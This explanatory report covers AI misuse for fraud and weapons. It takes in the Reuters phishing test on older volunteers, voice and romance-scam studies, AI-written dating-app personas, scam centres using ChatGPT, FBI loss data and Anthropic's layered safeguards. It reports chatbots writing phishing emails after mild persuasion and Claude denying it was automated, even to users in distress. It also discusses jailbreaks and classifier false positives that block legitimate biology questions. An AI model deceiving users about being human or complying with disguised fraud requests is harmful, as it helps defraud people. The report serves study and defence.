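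Reporting everyone who asks an alarming question would not work either, because nearly all of them are harmless. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning a poisoning. An automatic system flags 90% of the planners and only one in 10,000 of everyone else. It would flag 90 planners and about 10,000 other people, so the share of flagged users who are dangerous would be

90 ÷ (90 + 10,000) ≈ 0.9%

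The police would have to investigate more than a hundred people to find one planner, and the company would have handed over the private conversations of thousands of novelists, students and worried parents. Suppose instead that human reviewers read the flagged conversations first, correctly dismissing 99% of the harmless ones and wrongly dismissing 10% of the planners. The company would then report 81 planners and 100 other people, so about 45% of its reports would concern a real plan. These numbers are invented, but they show why a company needs both a detection system and careful human judgement before it calls the police, and why each stage will miss some planners.

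정 suggests that reviewers should weigh how specific a threat is, whether it names a target and how soon it might happen, and that companies should decide in advance who makes the decision. By these criteria, the ChatGPT user who asked about a toxin and mentioned killing their parents had at least named a target and a method. The remark may have been a joke or a test of the chatbot, but the police are better able than a software company to find out, and a mistaken visit would do little harm compared with two deaths.

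A company can face legal risk whether or not it reports a user's conversations. Under South Korean law, for instance, a company that voluntarily gives conversations to investigators may have to show that there was an urgent danger to life, but it may face a negligence claim if it stays silent. A company that looks for dangerous conversations may also take on more responsibility than one that never looks, which could discourage companies from looking.

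OpenAI now reports some users to law enforcement, and made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). The figure is OpenAI's own and has no breakdown, so it is unclear whether any referral concerned poisons or biology, or how many led police to a real danger. OpenAI also announced that ChatGPT would answer more cautiously when someone's recent chats show signs of possible violence. That would address a request like the one about the toxin only if the warning signs came before the question, and in the reported conversation they came after the answer.

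Republican congressman Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill in May 2026 that would require AI companies to report evidence of dangerous threats, Digi.no reports. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in Congress in June, would give developers of the most advanced models seven days to report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents, including biological and chemical threats. As CybersecAsia describes it, the act is mainly about what models can do and how they fail, so a user who threatens a relative seems to fit Moran's bill better.

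None of this fits the scientists in Anthropic's cases very well. They had threatened nobody, and some worked for the governments whose police would have to investigate them. When Anthropic shares such findings with the authorities, it is supplying intelligence about foreign research more than reporting a crime. This can help governments prepare defences, and Anthropic argues that AI companies now see things that governments cannot. But a private company's guess about a scientist's intentions may also end up in an intelligence file, where the scientist cannot answer it.

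## The phishing experiment on older volunteers

Fraud is easier to test than weapons because researchers can stage a harmless version of the crime and count how many people fall for it. In September 2025, Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam* described a test the news agency ran with Fred Heiding, a Harvard researcher who studies phishing. Reporters asked six chatbots to write phishing emails aimed at older people. Heiding sent nine of the emails to 108 older volunteers in California, and about 11% of them clicked on a link.

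### What the chatbots would write

The reporters tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. The chatbots mostly refused when a request made the fraud obvious, but all six wrote deceptive emails after mild persuasion or a simple pretext. ChatGPT, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek also gave detailed advice on running a whole campaign, and wrote messages impersonating the US tax authority and major banks.

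The chatbots' refusals were inconsistent. Grok turned down one request and granted it a few minutes later in a new conversation. ChatGPT and Meta AI did the same with another request, which Claude and Gemini refused every time.

The reporters were looking for requests that worked, so their tests do not give a refusal rate. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, measured one separately by putting 40 requests, ten in each of four categories, to six models. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 helped least. Each of the other four complied with at least 70% of the requests in one or more categories. The sample was small, and another AI model marked the answers. The requests in one category did not mention a crime, so some of the answers the researchers counted as failures went to people who had given no sign of bad intent.

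### Twelve clicks

Heiding and Reuters recruited the unpaid volunteers through a large seniors' community and a seniors' computer club. Everyone consented to take part in a behavioural study on emails, and Harvard's human-subjects committee approved the study. Anyone who clicked the link went straight to a page that explained the email was part of the study and asked a few questions. The researchers took no money or banking details.

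Twelve of the 108 volunteers clicked, or 11.1%. If each volunteer counts once, the standard error is

√(0.111 × 0.889 ÷ 108) ≈ 3.0 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval is about 6% to 18%, calculated with the Wilson method, which works better for small percentages than adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors.

The rate per email was much lower. Each volunteer received between one and three emails, and 12 of the 268 emails drew a click, which is 4.5%. Someone who receives two and a half emails, the average in this study, and has a 4.5% chance of clicking on each has a chance of clicking at least once of

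1 − (1 − 0.045)^2.5 ≈ 11%

Reuters mentions that clients of Proofpoint, a cybersecurity company, sent test emails to their own employees in 2024, and that 5.8% of the emails fooled the recipient. This is a share of emails, so it should be compared with the experiment's figure of 4.5%, not 11%. By that measure, the chatbots' emails did no better than ordinary test emails, although employees at work and older volunteers at home may react quite differently.

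The reporters chose the nine emails, out of several dozen, that seemed most likely to deceive, which probably raised the click rate. But Heiding and Lermen think the volunteers may have been unusually careful, because they knew they were in a study about emails and received several within a few days. It is unclear which effect was larger.

The test was not designed to compare chatbots. Meta AI's emails drew eight clicks from 91 sent, Grok's drew three from 83, and Claude's drew one from 22. DeepSeek's 40 emails and ChatGPT's 33 drew none. (The email counts add up to 269, one more than the total the researchers give.) With only 33 emails sent, ChatGPT's true click rate could still be almost 9%, about the same as Meta AI's. The emails also had different subjects, and how tempting the offer was may matter more than which chatbot wrote it.

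*Jailbreaking AI models to phish elderly victims* reports that the most successful email drew clicks from about 9% of its recipients. Its higher click rate may be mostly luck. If all nine emails had been equally good and each had gone to 30 people, the best would have reached 10% or more about three times in four.

A click also doesn't lead to a financial loss unless the person then hands over money or details and the payment goes through. One volunteer who clicked, a retired 85-year-old doctor, had earlier given his card details to a real fraudster, but his bank blocked the charge.

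No volunteer received an email written by a person, which is the largest gap in the design. The test showed that chatbots can write emails that fool some older people, but it did not show whether those emails fool more people than emails that fraudsters write themselves.

### Human-written emails for comparison

An earlier experiment by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues did include human-written emails. They ran it in 2024, with models that are now long out of date, and published it in a journal in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*. Spear phishing is phishing tailored to its target. They randomly divided 101 people, recruited mainly around universities, into four groups.

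| Email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Adapted from ordinary spam | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| AI, with human corrections | 56% |

The equal scores for AI and experts are weak evidence that the two are equally effective, because each group had only about 25 people. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 28 points worse with AI to 27 points better. A fault also changed how the link appeared in 11 of the 24 expert emails. Eight of the people who received those emails clicked (72%), compared with five of the other 13 (38%). The experts might have done worse without the fault, though 13 people are too few to tell.

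The emails also differed in how much they were tailored to each person. The AI system searched the web for each person's work and interests and wrote an individual email, while the experts' approach was designed to appeal to researchers in many fields. The experts might have won if they had had as much information about each person. But when the study team did the same work by hand for four people, it took about 34 minutes per person, compared with under three minutes for AI with human corrections.

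The paper's economic model shows how much this matters. It assumes that 2.35% of clicks lead to a payment, that a payment is worth $136 and that the fraudster could otherwise earn $2.25 an hour, the global average wage. A person working with the automated system sends 60 emails an hour at five cents each, and an expert sends two at one cent each. The hourly profits are

AI: 60 × (0.538 × 0.0235 × $136 − $0.05) − $2.25 ≈ $98

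Expert: 2 × (0.542 × 0.0235 × $136 − $0.01) − $2.25 ≈ $1.20

Each email earns about $1.70 in both cases, so nearly all of the difference comes from volume. The dollar figures are shaky because the 2.35% comes from legitimate marketing and, as the researchers acknowledge, the model leaves out the work of turning a click into a payment. It also leaves out the cost of building the system, which they estimate at about $16,000.

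Click rates in this experiment were far higher than among the older volunteers, but this does not show that students are easier to fool. The 2024 emails were personalized, and the participants had signed up for what the researchers called targeted marketing emails, so they more or less expected a message about their own field.

*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) describes a more recent comparison, in which 70 people recruited online rated emails without knowing that the study was about AI. They found targeted emails written by AI significantly less suspicious than real spear-phishing emails collected by the APWG, an industry group. The comparison may favour the AI because such collections consist of emails that somebody spotted. Rating an email is also a different task from deciding whether to click on it.

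### Cloned voices and week-long chats

*Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Verdun and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these experiments, tested scam calls on 4,100 American adults. Each person judged one recording or transcript, made with one of six AI voice systems or a human voice. Of the people who judged an AI scam, 16.5% said they would do what the caller asked or were unsure.

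The caller's story made a large difference to the results. The researchers' summary, *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, reports that a cloned voice of a sister in distress did best, at 36.1%, while calls about a bank card or an email account did much worse. A human voice asking for a donation reached 32.6%. How persuasive listeners found the caller predicted their answers better than whether they thought the caller was human.

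Listeners identified AI voices as AI 70.3% of the time but recognised human callers as human only 24% to 46% of the time. They seem to have suspected callers in general of being AI, without being able to tell the difference.

The volunteers were describing how they would respond to an imagined call, and counting "unsure" as compliance raises the reported rates. Someone on a real call might hang up at once, or might panic and pay. The economic case for AI voice scams is also weaker than for email. The researchers estimate that human callers would lose $27 an hour at American wages, while calls using the best AI voices would earn $1 to $3 an hour. An attacker would need at least 226 days of continuous calls to recover the cost of building the system. Assuming American wages also makes AI look better by comparison, since some scam operations use forced labour.

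Scams that depend on friendship or romance take much longer than a phone call. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) had 22 people text for a week with two partners they believed were human. One was a person and the other was an AI system built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both followed a plan based on real scammers' methods but kept the conversation platonic. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

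About ten participants (46%) installed the app the AI recommended, and about four (18%) installed the one the human partners recommended. Participants also reported significantly more trust in the AI (p = 0.007). The gap in installations is suggestive but not conclusive. Depending on how many people installed both apps, chance would produce a gap this large in 3% to 18% of such experiments. The AI and the human partners also recommended different apps, one for productivity and one for puzzles, and some people may have wanted one more than the other.

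The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, so experienced criminals might have done better. Participants sent the AI 70% to 80% of their messages, and some praised it as a good listener. Cheap labour may be another reason for this, as much as skill, because a person with other things to do cannot be as attentive as a program. An ethics board approved the deception, and the researchers monitored the chats for distress and told participants about the deception afterwards. Twenty of the 22 then identified the AI, although nearly all of those who had become suspicious during the week had decided that the AI was human.

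### Whether chatbots refuse now

Google retrained Gemini after learning of the results but would not tell Reuters what it changed. Anthropic said phishing breaks its rules and that it may suspend people who use Claude for it. Meta said it invests in safeguards and keeps testing its products. OpenAI declined to comment on the tests but said it works to find and stop scammers. DeepSeek and xAI, which made Grok, did not respond.

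OpenAI had already reported in March 2023 that GPT-4 could help draft phishing emails, and said that it had trained its models to refuse malicious requests. Soon after the Reuters investigation, the cryptocurrency news site Protos tested several chatbots and found that most would write phishing messages (*These AI chatbots are happy to help you run a crypto scam*).

A larger test gave a more reassuring result. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports 20,088 evaluations of 14 models on romance scams, impersonation of company bosses and identity theft. The models refused or gave only generic information in 88.5% of cases and produced something ready to use in 5.6%. Two open-weight models with their safeguards removed produced ready-to-use material in 22.5% of cases.

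Mai and colleagues' results are compatible with Reuters' because the tests measured different things. The reporters could keep trying until a chatbot wrote one good email. Mai and colleagues fixed their requests in advance, covered every stage of a crime from planning to avoiding detection, and graded every answer. In their test too, requests that sounded innocent got noticeably more help than openly criminal ones. They also had no comparison group using a search engine, and relied on experts to judge what a search would have found.

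The newest models in the evaluation date from 2025, and its requests were not the ones Reuters used. It therefore cannot show whether Google's retraining worked, or how chatbots in late 2026 would respond to the same reporters.

### Why refusing is hard

Heiding and colleagues argue that only the sender's intentions separate a high-quality phishing email from a legitimate one. A phishing email can offer a discount or ask for a donation and urge people to click soon, just as marketing from shops and charities does. A chatbot cannot see the sender's intentions, and it usually cannot check whether the charity exists or where the link will lead. But if it refused to write any persuasive email with a link, it would be of little use to honest charities and shops.

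Even an explicit request for a phishing email can be legitimate, since companies such as Proofpoint's clients send their staff millions of fake ones as training. Requests for a tax demand in the government's name or an email asking pensioners for their life savings are much easier to judge, because very few honest people need them. Some chatbots wrote these messages anyway, which is harder to defend.

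Companies also have a commercial reason to be lenient. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Reuters that the company with the least restrictive policies has an advantage in attracting users. Dave Willner, who used to lead OpenAI's trust and safety team, said companies must balance blocking too much against blocking too little to stay competitive.

A program that checks incoming mail has more information to use, because it has access to the sender's address. In the 2024 tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged about 97% of 363 phishing emails and often listed the sender as a reason. It flagged none of 18 legitimate emails, but with so small a sample, its true false-positive rate could be as high as 15%. GPT-4o caught only 15% of the AI-written emails from the experiment.

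Scams are harder to filter in long conversations than in single emails. Gressel and colleagues ran three companies' content filters on 250 invented romance-scam dialogues that stopped before any request for money. One of the filters, Meta's Llama Guard 3, had caught nearly all of a set of fake tax scams, which are full of threats and urgency. None of the three correctly identified any of the romance scams. They flagged a few dialogues, but for irrelevant reasons, such as a friendly joke that one filter classified as harassment. The researchers suggest looking for patterns across a whole conversation, such as rapid intimacy followed by talk of investments. But the victim may already trust the scammer by the time money comes up, and a filter that acted on intimacy alone would flag many people who were only flirting.

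## AI-run dating apps and how providers police fraud

Gressel and colleagues found that content filters could not recognise invented romance-scam dialogues. In September 2026, Anthropic reported a real case of the same problem on a much larger scale. A studio in China was running more than 20 dating apps for American users and advertising them as fully human, but about three in four of the profiles that people saw were invented personas whose messages Claude wrote. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 personas exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people.

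That averages at most about 94 messages per person, or roughly seven a day. The number probably varied widely, since some people would have left after a few messages while others kept chatting every day. Matching and messaging used up an allowance, and people bought virtual coins to continue. The studio therefore made money by prolonging conversations, whereas a typical romance fraudster works towards a large request for money.

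The public knows little about the people affected. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic披露AI相亲骗局* (2026), a Chinese news account, notes that Anthropic did not disclose their ages, their total losses or the studio's name, and that no third party has verified its findings. Like Anthropic's biology cases, this case does not show how common such activity is.

### How the studio divided the work

The personas chatted without supervision. The studio instructed them never to admit that they were automated and to deflect requests for photos or video calls. According to CNA's *‘They did actually feel real’* (2026), it recruited real people for what Claude could not do, mainly live video calls. These workers also followed users back on social media, and the studio paid them for each message, call and follow. To write their messages, they tapped one of three replies suggested by a weaker model from another company.

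A video call with one of these workers was good evidence that the person existed, but not that they had written the messages. 虎嗅网's *Anthropic报告揭示AI冒充真人* (2026), a Chinese commentary, argues that this division of work changes the economics of deception. A person can sincerely keep up only a few relationships a day, but a handful of people can vouch for thousands of personas if they appear only when a user asks for proof.

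A rough calculation gives an idea of the labour saved. Suppose a person needs 30 seconds to read a message and answer it. Writing all the messages by hand would take

2,360,000 × 30 seconds ≈ 19,700 hours

which is two weeks of full-time work for about 250 people. If they only had to tap a suggested reply, at five seconds each, about 40 people could do it. Most of the saving would therefore be available even to a fraudster who had a person approve every message.

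The financial saving may be less impressive. At $2.25 an hour, the global average wage in Heiding and colleagues' phishing model, the 250 people would have cost about $44,000, or less than two cents a message. But the studio would also have had to find and supervise 250 people who could flirt convincingly in English, any of whom might have reported the operation.

The apps still needed some human workers. About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, because users wanted proof that a chatbot could not give. If fake live video becomes cheap and convincing, fraudsters will need fewer of these workers. They will still have to attract users and collect payments, and using a model to write the messages doesn't make either task much easier.

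Anthropic considers the network similar to a 2025 case, but larger. In that case, someone ran a bot that wrote dating messages for other scammers. Anthropic found no new technique for misusing a model in the network.

### Why Claude kept answering

The studio gave Claude a system prompt, the standing instructions that a business writes for a model and that users do not normally see. According to Anthropic, the prompt resembled one for an ordinary role-play or companion app, in which people knowingly chat with an invented character. Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges Anthropic sampled. The chats were fraudulent because the apps claimed to be fully human and people paid believing this, but those facts lay outside the chats themselves.

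Policing fraud differs from blocking dangerous technical questions mainly because a fraudulent message can contain nothing dangerous, as when a dating persona asks how someone's day went. Someone who asks how to make a weapon has to mention something about the weapon, which gives a classifier dangerous content to look for even if the sender's purpose is unclear.

The prompt's one warning sign was the instruction never to admit to being automated. The makers of an honest role-playing game might write something similar, because players don't want to be constantly reminded that a character is artificial. But a model could still admit it whenever someone sincerely asks whether they are talking to a person, which would have revealed the truth to the users who most wanted to know. A model would sometimes mistake a line in a story for a sincere question, but spoiling a game does less harm than helping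 to deceive a paying user.

Claude could not see the whole fraud from a single conversation, but that does not excuse every answer. In a small number of the sampled exchanges, including when users disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning and still replied in character. It had enough information to break character and encourage the person to find real help.

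A sign of fraud that is almost useless in one conversation can become strong evidence when a provider compares many conversations from the same account. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that one companion app in 1,000 is deceptive, and that users ask whether a persona is real and get an evasive answer in 1% of chats on honest apps and 5% of chats on deceptive ones. After a single chat with an evasive answer, the probability that the app is deceptive is still only about 0.5%. After 1,000 chats, an honest app would have produced about ten evasive answers and a deceptive one about 50, a difference far too large to attribute to chance.

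The studio made such comparisons harder by spreading its activity over many throwaway accounts, most of them connected to networks that resell access to AI models. It also used different companies' models for different jobs, with one suggesting replies for the workers and another editing profile pictures. Each provider saw only part of the business, and that part could look innocent.

### Scam centres that use ChatGPT

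In the fraud OpenAI has reported, people usually do most of the talking and use AI to help. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes networks, probably operating from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, that used ChatGPT mainly to translate, write messages and produce social media posts. One network invited people to an investment group chat in which every other participant was fake. It translated the whole conversation from Chinese in a single block. OpenAI concluded that most fraudsters were fitting AI into old schemes rather than inventing new ones.

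Three people who had been forced to work in scam compounds told Reuters they had routinely used ChatGPT to translate, play roles and answer victims' questions credibly. One of them, Duncan Okindo from Kenya, spent about four months in a compound on the Myanmar-Thailand border and said ChatGPT was the AI tool scammers used most. Three accounts are too few to show how widespread the practice is, but they match what OpenAI found in its users' chats.

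In a compound that uses forced labour, AI makes up for a lack of skills more than a lack of workers. Language is probably part of the reason the compound uses it. A worker who speaks no English can now deceive Americans, so the compound no longer has to choose workers who speak its victims' language.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes the closest parallel to the dating apps, a fake dating agency that probably operated from Cambodia and advertised to young men in Indonesia. An AI chatbot posing as a receptionist greeted those who responded, and human workers using ChatGPT then pressed them for increasingly large payments. The dating-app studio, by contrast, left most of the relationship to AI.

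The scammers' own messages suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify this, and fraudsters may exaggerate to impress their bosses. The company thinks targeted advertising played a large part in drawing people in. If so, better AI-written messages would have added little without a way to reach men who might respond.

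The newest case is in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), published in July. A network in or around the Cambodian city of Poipet ran investment, romance and gambling scams and posed as police officers collecting fines. It may have contacted hundreds of people, and its members mentioned individual victims losing thousands of dollars, but OpenAI does not know the total. Some users kept records of workers' debts and fines or discussed detention and escape attempts, so some of the people using ChatGPT to deceive others may have been trafficked themselves.

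### What providers do about fraud

Anthropic and OpenAI both have rules against fraud. These rules let a company close an account without proving a crime, though they do not stop a determined criminal. Much of this policing is voluntary, at least in the United States. Reuters found in 2025 that American laws generally targeted the people who committed AI fraud rather than the companies whose models they used.

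Monitoring whole accounts can reveal much more than checking single messages, partly because fraudsters also use chatbots for office work. Members of the fake dating agency asked ChatGPT to write daily reports on their victims, including how much to take from each in a final demand. A few gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked for tax advice. A translated love letter, which is weak evidence of fraud on its own, becomes strong evidence when the same account contains a list of victims.

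This kind of monitoring works best against fraudsters who are careless or who do everything in one place. It also usually detects fraud only after it has begun, because an account needs some history before the pattern is clear. The dating apps had already reached at least 25,000 people in the two weeks that Anthropic described.

Anthropic banned the dating-app studio's accounts, including those its employees held directly, but the bans did not close the apps. OpenAI has found that large scam centres often try to start again after a ban, like the platform that sold scientists access to Claude. When WhatsApp closed one network's fake investment groups, the network blamed false reports by a competitor.

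Providers share what they find with companies that see other parts of a fraud. OpenAI began investigating the Poipet network after a lead from WhatsApp, and later passed information to other companies and the authorities. Anthropic informed the AI companies whose models the dating-app studio had used, and gave Apple and Google details of the apps. An app store can remove an app for everyone, which an AI company cannot do. Banks and telephone companies have their own checks and may be able to stop a payment or a call.

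Warning the victims is harder because they were the studio's customers, and Anthropic probably had no direct way to contact them. Its report named ten of the dating apps, which helps only people who read the report or hear about it. Apple and Google could more easily notify people who installed an app from their stores, but neither Anthropic nor the news accounts of the case mention any such notice.

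### Using a chatbot to recognise a scam

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that people were also using ChatGPT to identify and avoid scams, millions of times a month. It estimated that this was up to three times as often as people used it to run scams. For every scam network in the report, OpenAI's investigators had seen ChatGPT correctly identify the scam for someone who asked.

The estimate is encouraging, but it does not show that ChatGPT prevents more fraud than it assists. A fraudster can use one answer on thousands of targets, while a person who checks a message usually protects only themselves. OpenAI did not publish how it made the estimate or how often ChatGPT's advice was wrong. The estimate may also miss a larger share of scams than of checks, because fraudsters have a reason to hide what they are doing.

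Checking messages with a chatbot probably works best when they contain a visible lie, such as a fake tax demand or a promise of guaranteed investment returns. It would have been less useful to someone on the dating apps, who could have pasted in weeks of conversation without finding anything suspicious, because the main lie was about who was writing.

### What loss figures can show

Official loss figures cover far more victims than any company's case reports. The main American source is the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which summarises complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center and counts those related to AI.

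| | Complaints | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|
| All ages, 2025 | 1,008,597 | $20.9 billion |
| All ages, AI-related, 2025 | 22,364 (2.2%) | $893 million (4.3%) |
| Aged 60 and over, 2024 | 147,127 | nearly $4.9 billion |
| Aged 60 and over, 2025 | 201,266 | $7.7 billion |
| Aged 60 and over, AI-related, 2025 | 3,143 (1.6%) | $352 million (4.5%) |

Complaints from people aged 60 and over rose by 37% in a year, and their losses rose by 59%. The reported totals are probably too low. AARP, an American organisation for people over 50, thinks they are only a fraction of the true toll because so much fraud goes unreported.

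A complaint counts as "AI-related" if it mentions AI, so the count may include frauds in which nobody used a model, such as a fake investment in an AI company. It must also omit many frauds that involved a model, since victims often cannot tell. In 2025, the FBI received 23,159 complaints about romance scams and similar abuses of trust, of which 626 mentioned AI. The dating-app network alone chatted with at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Many may have spent little or nothing, but those who did pay had no obvious reason to mention AI, or to complain at all.

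The FBI makes a weaker argument for the same conclusion. Victims lost $632 million to investment frauds with a reported link to AI, and more than $8 billion to investment fraud overall. The FBI says this gap demonstrates that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. But the gap could also exist because most investment fraudsters did not use AI, so it cannot show how many did.

AI-related complaints involved an average loss of about $40,000, compared with $20,699 for all complaints, but most of the difference probably comes from the type of crime. Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the AI-related losses, and its losses are large with or without AI, averaging about $145,000 per complaint when the complaint mentions AI and $119,000 overall. In romance scams and similar frauds, complaints that mentioned AI involved smaller losses on average, at about $30,000 compared with $40,000.

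The figures are an even weaker guide to how much of the recent rise AI caused. For people aged 60 and over, the FBI did not record AI-related complaints in 2023 or 2024, so there is no trend. Even if AI had played no part in their losses in 2024, the $352 million recorded in 2025 would account for only about 12% of the $2.9 billion increase. The true share could be higher because victims miss AI's involvement, or lower because some of those frauds would have happened anyway.

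Fraud losses were also rising quickly before chatbots were widely available. Across all ages, reported losses grew by 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, and ChatGPT was not released until the end of November 2022. Losses grew by 21%, 33% and 26% in the next three years. AI may still have had an effect, because growth might have slowed further without it. But attributing the recent growth to AI leaves the faster earlier growth unexplained.

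Changes in what people report can also distort the totals. Phishing and similar complaints from people aged 60 and over rose from 2,856 in 2023 to 48,064 in 2025. They account for almost half of the latest increase in this age group's complaints, but only about 1% of its losses. The seventeenfold rise may partly reflect changes in how people file complaints or how the FBI classifies them, not just an increase in phishing messages.

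Even a perfect count of frauds involving AI would not measure the harm AI caused, because some of the money would have been stolen anyway. If fraudsters took $100 million with AI and would have taken $80 million without it, AI caused $20 million of the losses. Nobody can observe the $80 million directly, but comparing countries might help estimate it. If translation is one of AI's main contributions to fraud, losses should have risen fastest where few foreign fraudsters could previously write the local language.

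## How developers block requests for weapons help

AI companies usually detect fraud only after an account has built up a history. That may be too late for a weapon that could kill thousands of people, so the companies try to stop their chatbots from giving weapons help in the first place. Anthropic has described its safeguards in unusual detail, including some of their failures.

### Acting before there was proof

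Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stricter protections, which it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes them as meant to make the model harder to misuse for weapons and harder to steal. Earlier models had only ASL-2 protections, which mainly involved training the model to refuse dangerous requests and defending it against opportunistic thieves.

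A model reaches the ASL-3 capability threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain, make or use CBRN weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but its policy also requires ASL-3 protections when the company has not yet determined that a model is far enough below the threshold.

One test left it unclear whether Opus 4 had crossed Anthropic's threshold. People who used Opus 4 to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon scored 2.53 times as high as those with only the internet (63% against 25%). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) puts the company's threshold for this test at 2.8. The 63% has a margin of 13 points either way, so even if the 25% were exact, the ratio could be anywhere from 2.0 (50 ÷ 25) to 3.0 (76 ÷ 25). The weaker Claude Sonnet 4 reached only 1.70, and Anthropic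 released it under ASL-2.

Anthropic also had practical reasons to act early. It wanted the protections ready before a model definitely needed them and expected the first version to need a lot of fixing. Test results take longer to interpret as models approach the threshold, so waiting for a clear answer could have meant delaying the model for a long time or releasing it without the protections.

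This argument is strongest when unnecessary protection does little harm. The first safeguards covered a narrow range of questions about biological weapons, so few users would have noticed them. A year later, Anthropic was blocking most biology questions on its most capable public model, so being too cautious did much more harm.

### What happens to a request

Anthropic removes some material from its models' training data to reduce their dangerous abilities. The models may still infer some of the missing information from related knowledge, and Anthropic accepts that a sophisticated attacker with a copy of a model could plausibly train those abilities back in.

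Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. Refusals work best when the danger is obvious. They often fail against jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that make it disregard its limits. Anthropic says that effective jailbreaks for most of today's models are widely known, so it does not rely on refusals alone.

Classifiers check the answer as well as the request, because a harmless-looking request can lead to a harmful reply. They can stop the answer while the model is still writing it. To build its classifiers, Anthropic wrote a set of rules, or "constitution", that sorted uses into three groups: forbidden, possibly legitimate but relevant to weapons, and clearly harmless. It then generated artificial examples of each and trained language models to tell them apart.

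Anthropic deliberately left gaps in its first classifiers. Biosecurity experts had advised the company that AI would contribute most by helping repeatedly with a long, failure-prone process, so it did not set out to block single facts that anyone can look up. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said the company was also not trying to block help with every weapon that might kill people but would not cause a pandemic. Classifiers designed this way would do little about poisons, the subject of most of the alarming questions that people put to ChatGPT.

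A company can also review conversations after they happen. Because no user is waiting, this review can use more computing power to look for jailbreaks that the first check missed, but by then the user already has the answer. In 2025, Anthropic called this review an important backstop, but by February 2026 the company had given it less priority because the results were not useful enough to act on. Four months later, Anthropic began keeping all conversations with its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests, so later review may have become more important again.

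The remaining layers apply to users rather than individual requests. Kaplan told TIME that Anthropic removes users who consistently try to jailbreak Claude. Its investigators can examine a whole account and warn other companies or the authorities, as they did with some of the scientists in the September cases. These measures miss anyone who has not yet attracted attention, and banned users can return under new names.

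Several imperfect layers can together provide strong protection if they fail for different reasons. If three layers each missed one dangerous request in ten, independently of the others, only one request in 1,000 would get past all three. In practice, a request that looks like ordinary research may get past the model, the classifier and the investigator for the same reason, so the protection is weaker than in this calculation.

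### Why most flagged requests are harmless

Suppose a company receives 10 million biology requests, of which 100 are malicious. Its classifier catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest:

100 × 0.95 = 95 malicious requests caught

9,999,900 × 0.005 ≈ 50,000 harmless requests flagged

Only about one in 530 flagged requests is malicious, even though the classifier is right more than 99% of the time. Having a person review each flagged request for five minutes would take about 4,200 hours, or a year's work for two people.

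These numbers are invented, but the error rates are similar to some that researchers have measured. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025), which introduced Anthropic's method, tested a research version on 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts. The classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. Anthropic reported that it had cut false positives significantly before launch and that the added computing was moderate. It has changed the classifiers repeatedly since then, so the research figures do not describe the present system.

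False positives also fall unevenly across users. In the example, one harmless request in 200 triggers the classifier on average, but a virologist's ordinary questions are more likely to trigger it than a schoolchild's because they look much more like a weapon-maker's. If 1,000 virologists received half of the false flags, each would be blocked 25 times, while most other users would never notice the classifier.

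The example also helps explain why Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, which it describes as techniques that extract detailed, accurate answers to most questions in a subject. Suppose a plotter needs 40 answers. If each dangerous request had a separate 5% chance of getting through, the plotter would get about two. With a jailbreak that worked every time, the plotter would get all 40, regardless of the classifier's average catch rate.

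A company can reduce false positives by narrowing the classifier or by exempting users it has verified. The table applies each remedy to the example. The second row assumes that a narrower classifier wrongly flags 85% fewer harmless requests and catches as many malicious ones as before. The third row assumes that verified biologists send 40,000 of the 50,000 harmless requests that the classifier would flag, and five of the 100 malicious ones.

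| | Harmless requests flagged | Malicious requests caught | Flags that are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 50,000 | 95 | 1 in 530 |
| Narrower classifier | 7,500 | 95 | 1 in 80 |
| Verified biologists exempt | 10,000 | 90 | 1 in 110 |

Both remedies make each flag more informative, but a narrower classifier would probably miss a few more malicious requests, and the exemption lets through all five malicious requests from biologists. Those five could matter more than the others because a trained biologist is better able to use the answers.

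### From biological weapons to most of biology

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with much broader restrictions. Its classifiers flagged almost any request about biology or chemistry. A less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, then answered instead, and the user saw a notice. This switch is called a fallback. Opus models have their own safeguards, so a dangerous request could still be refused.

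Anthropic said it made the change because it had become concerned about well-funded groups seeking help with high-risk research, and because its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, models of this class predicted a property of viruses used in gene therapy better than specialised software did, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

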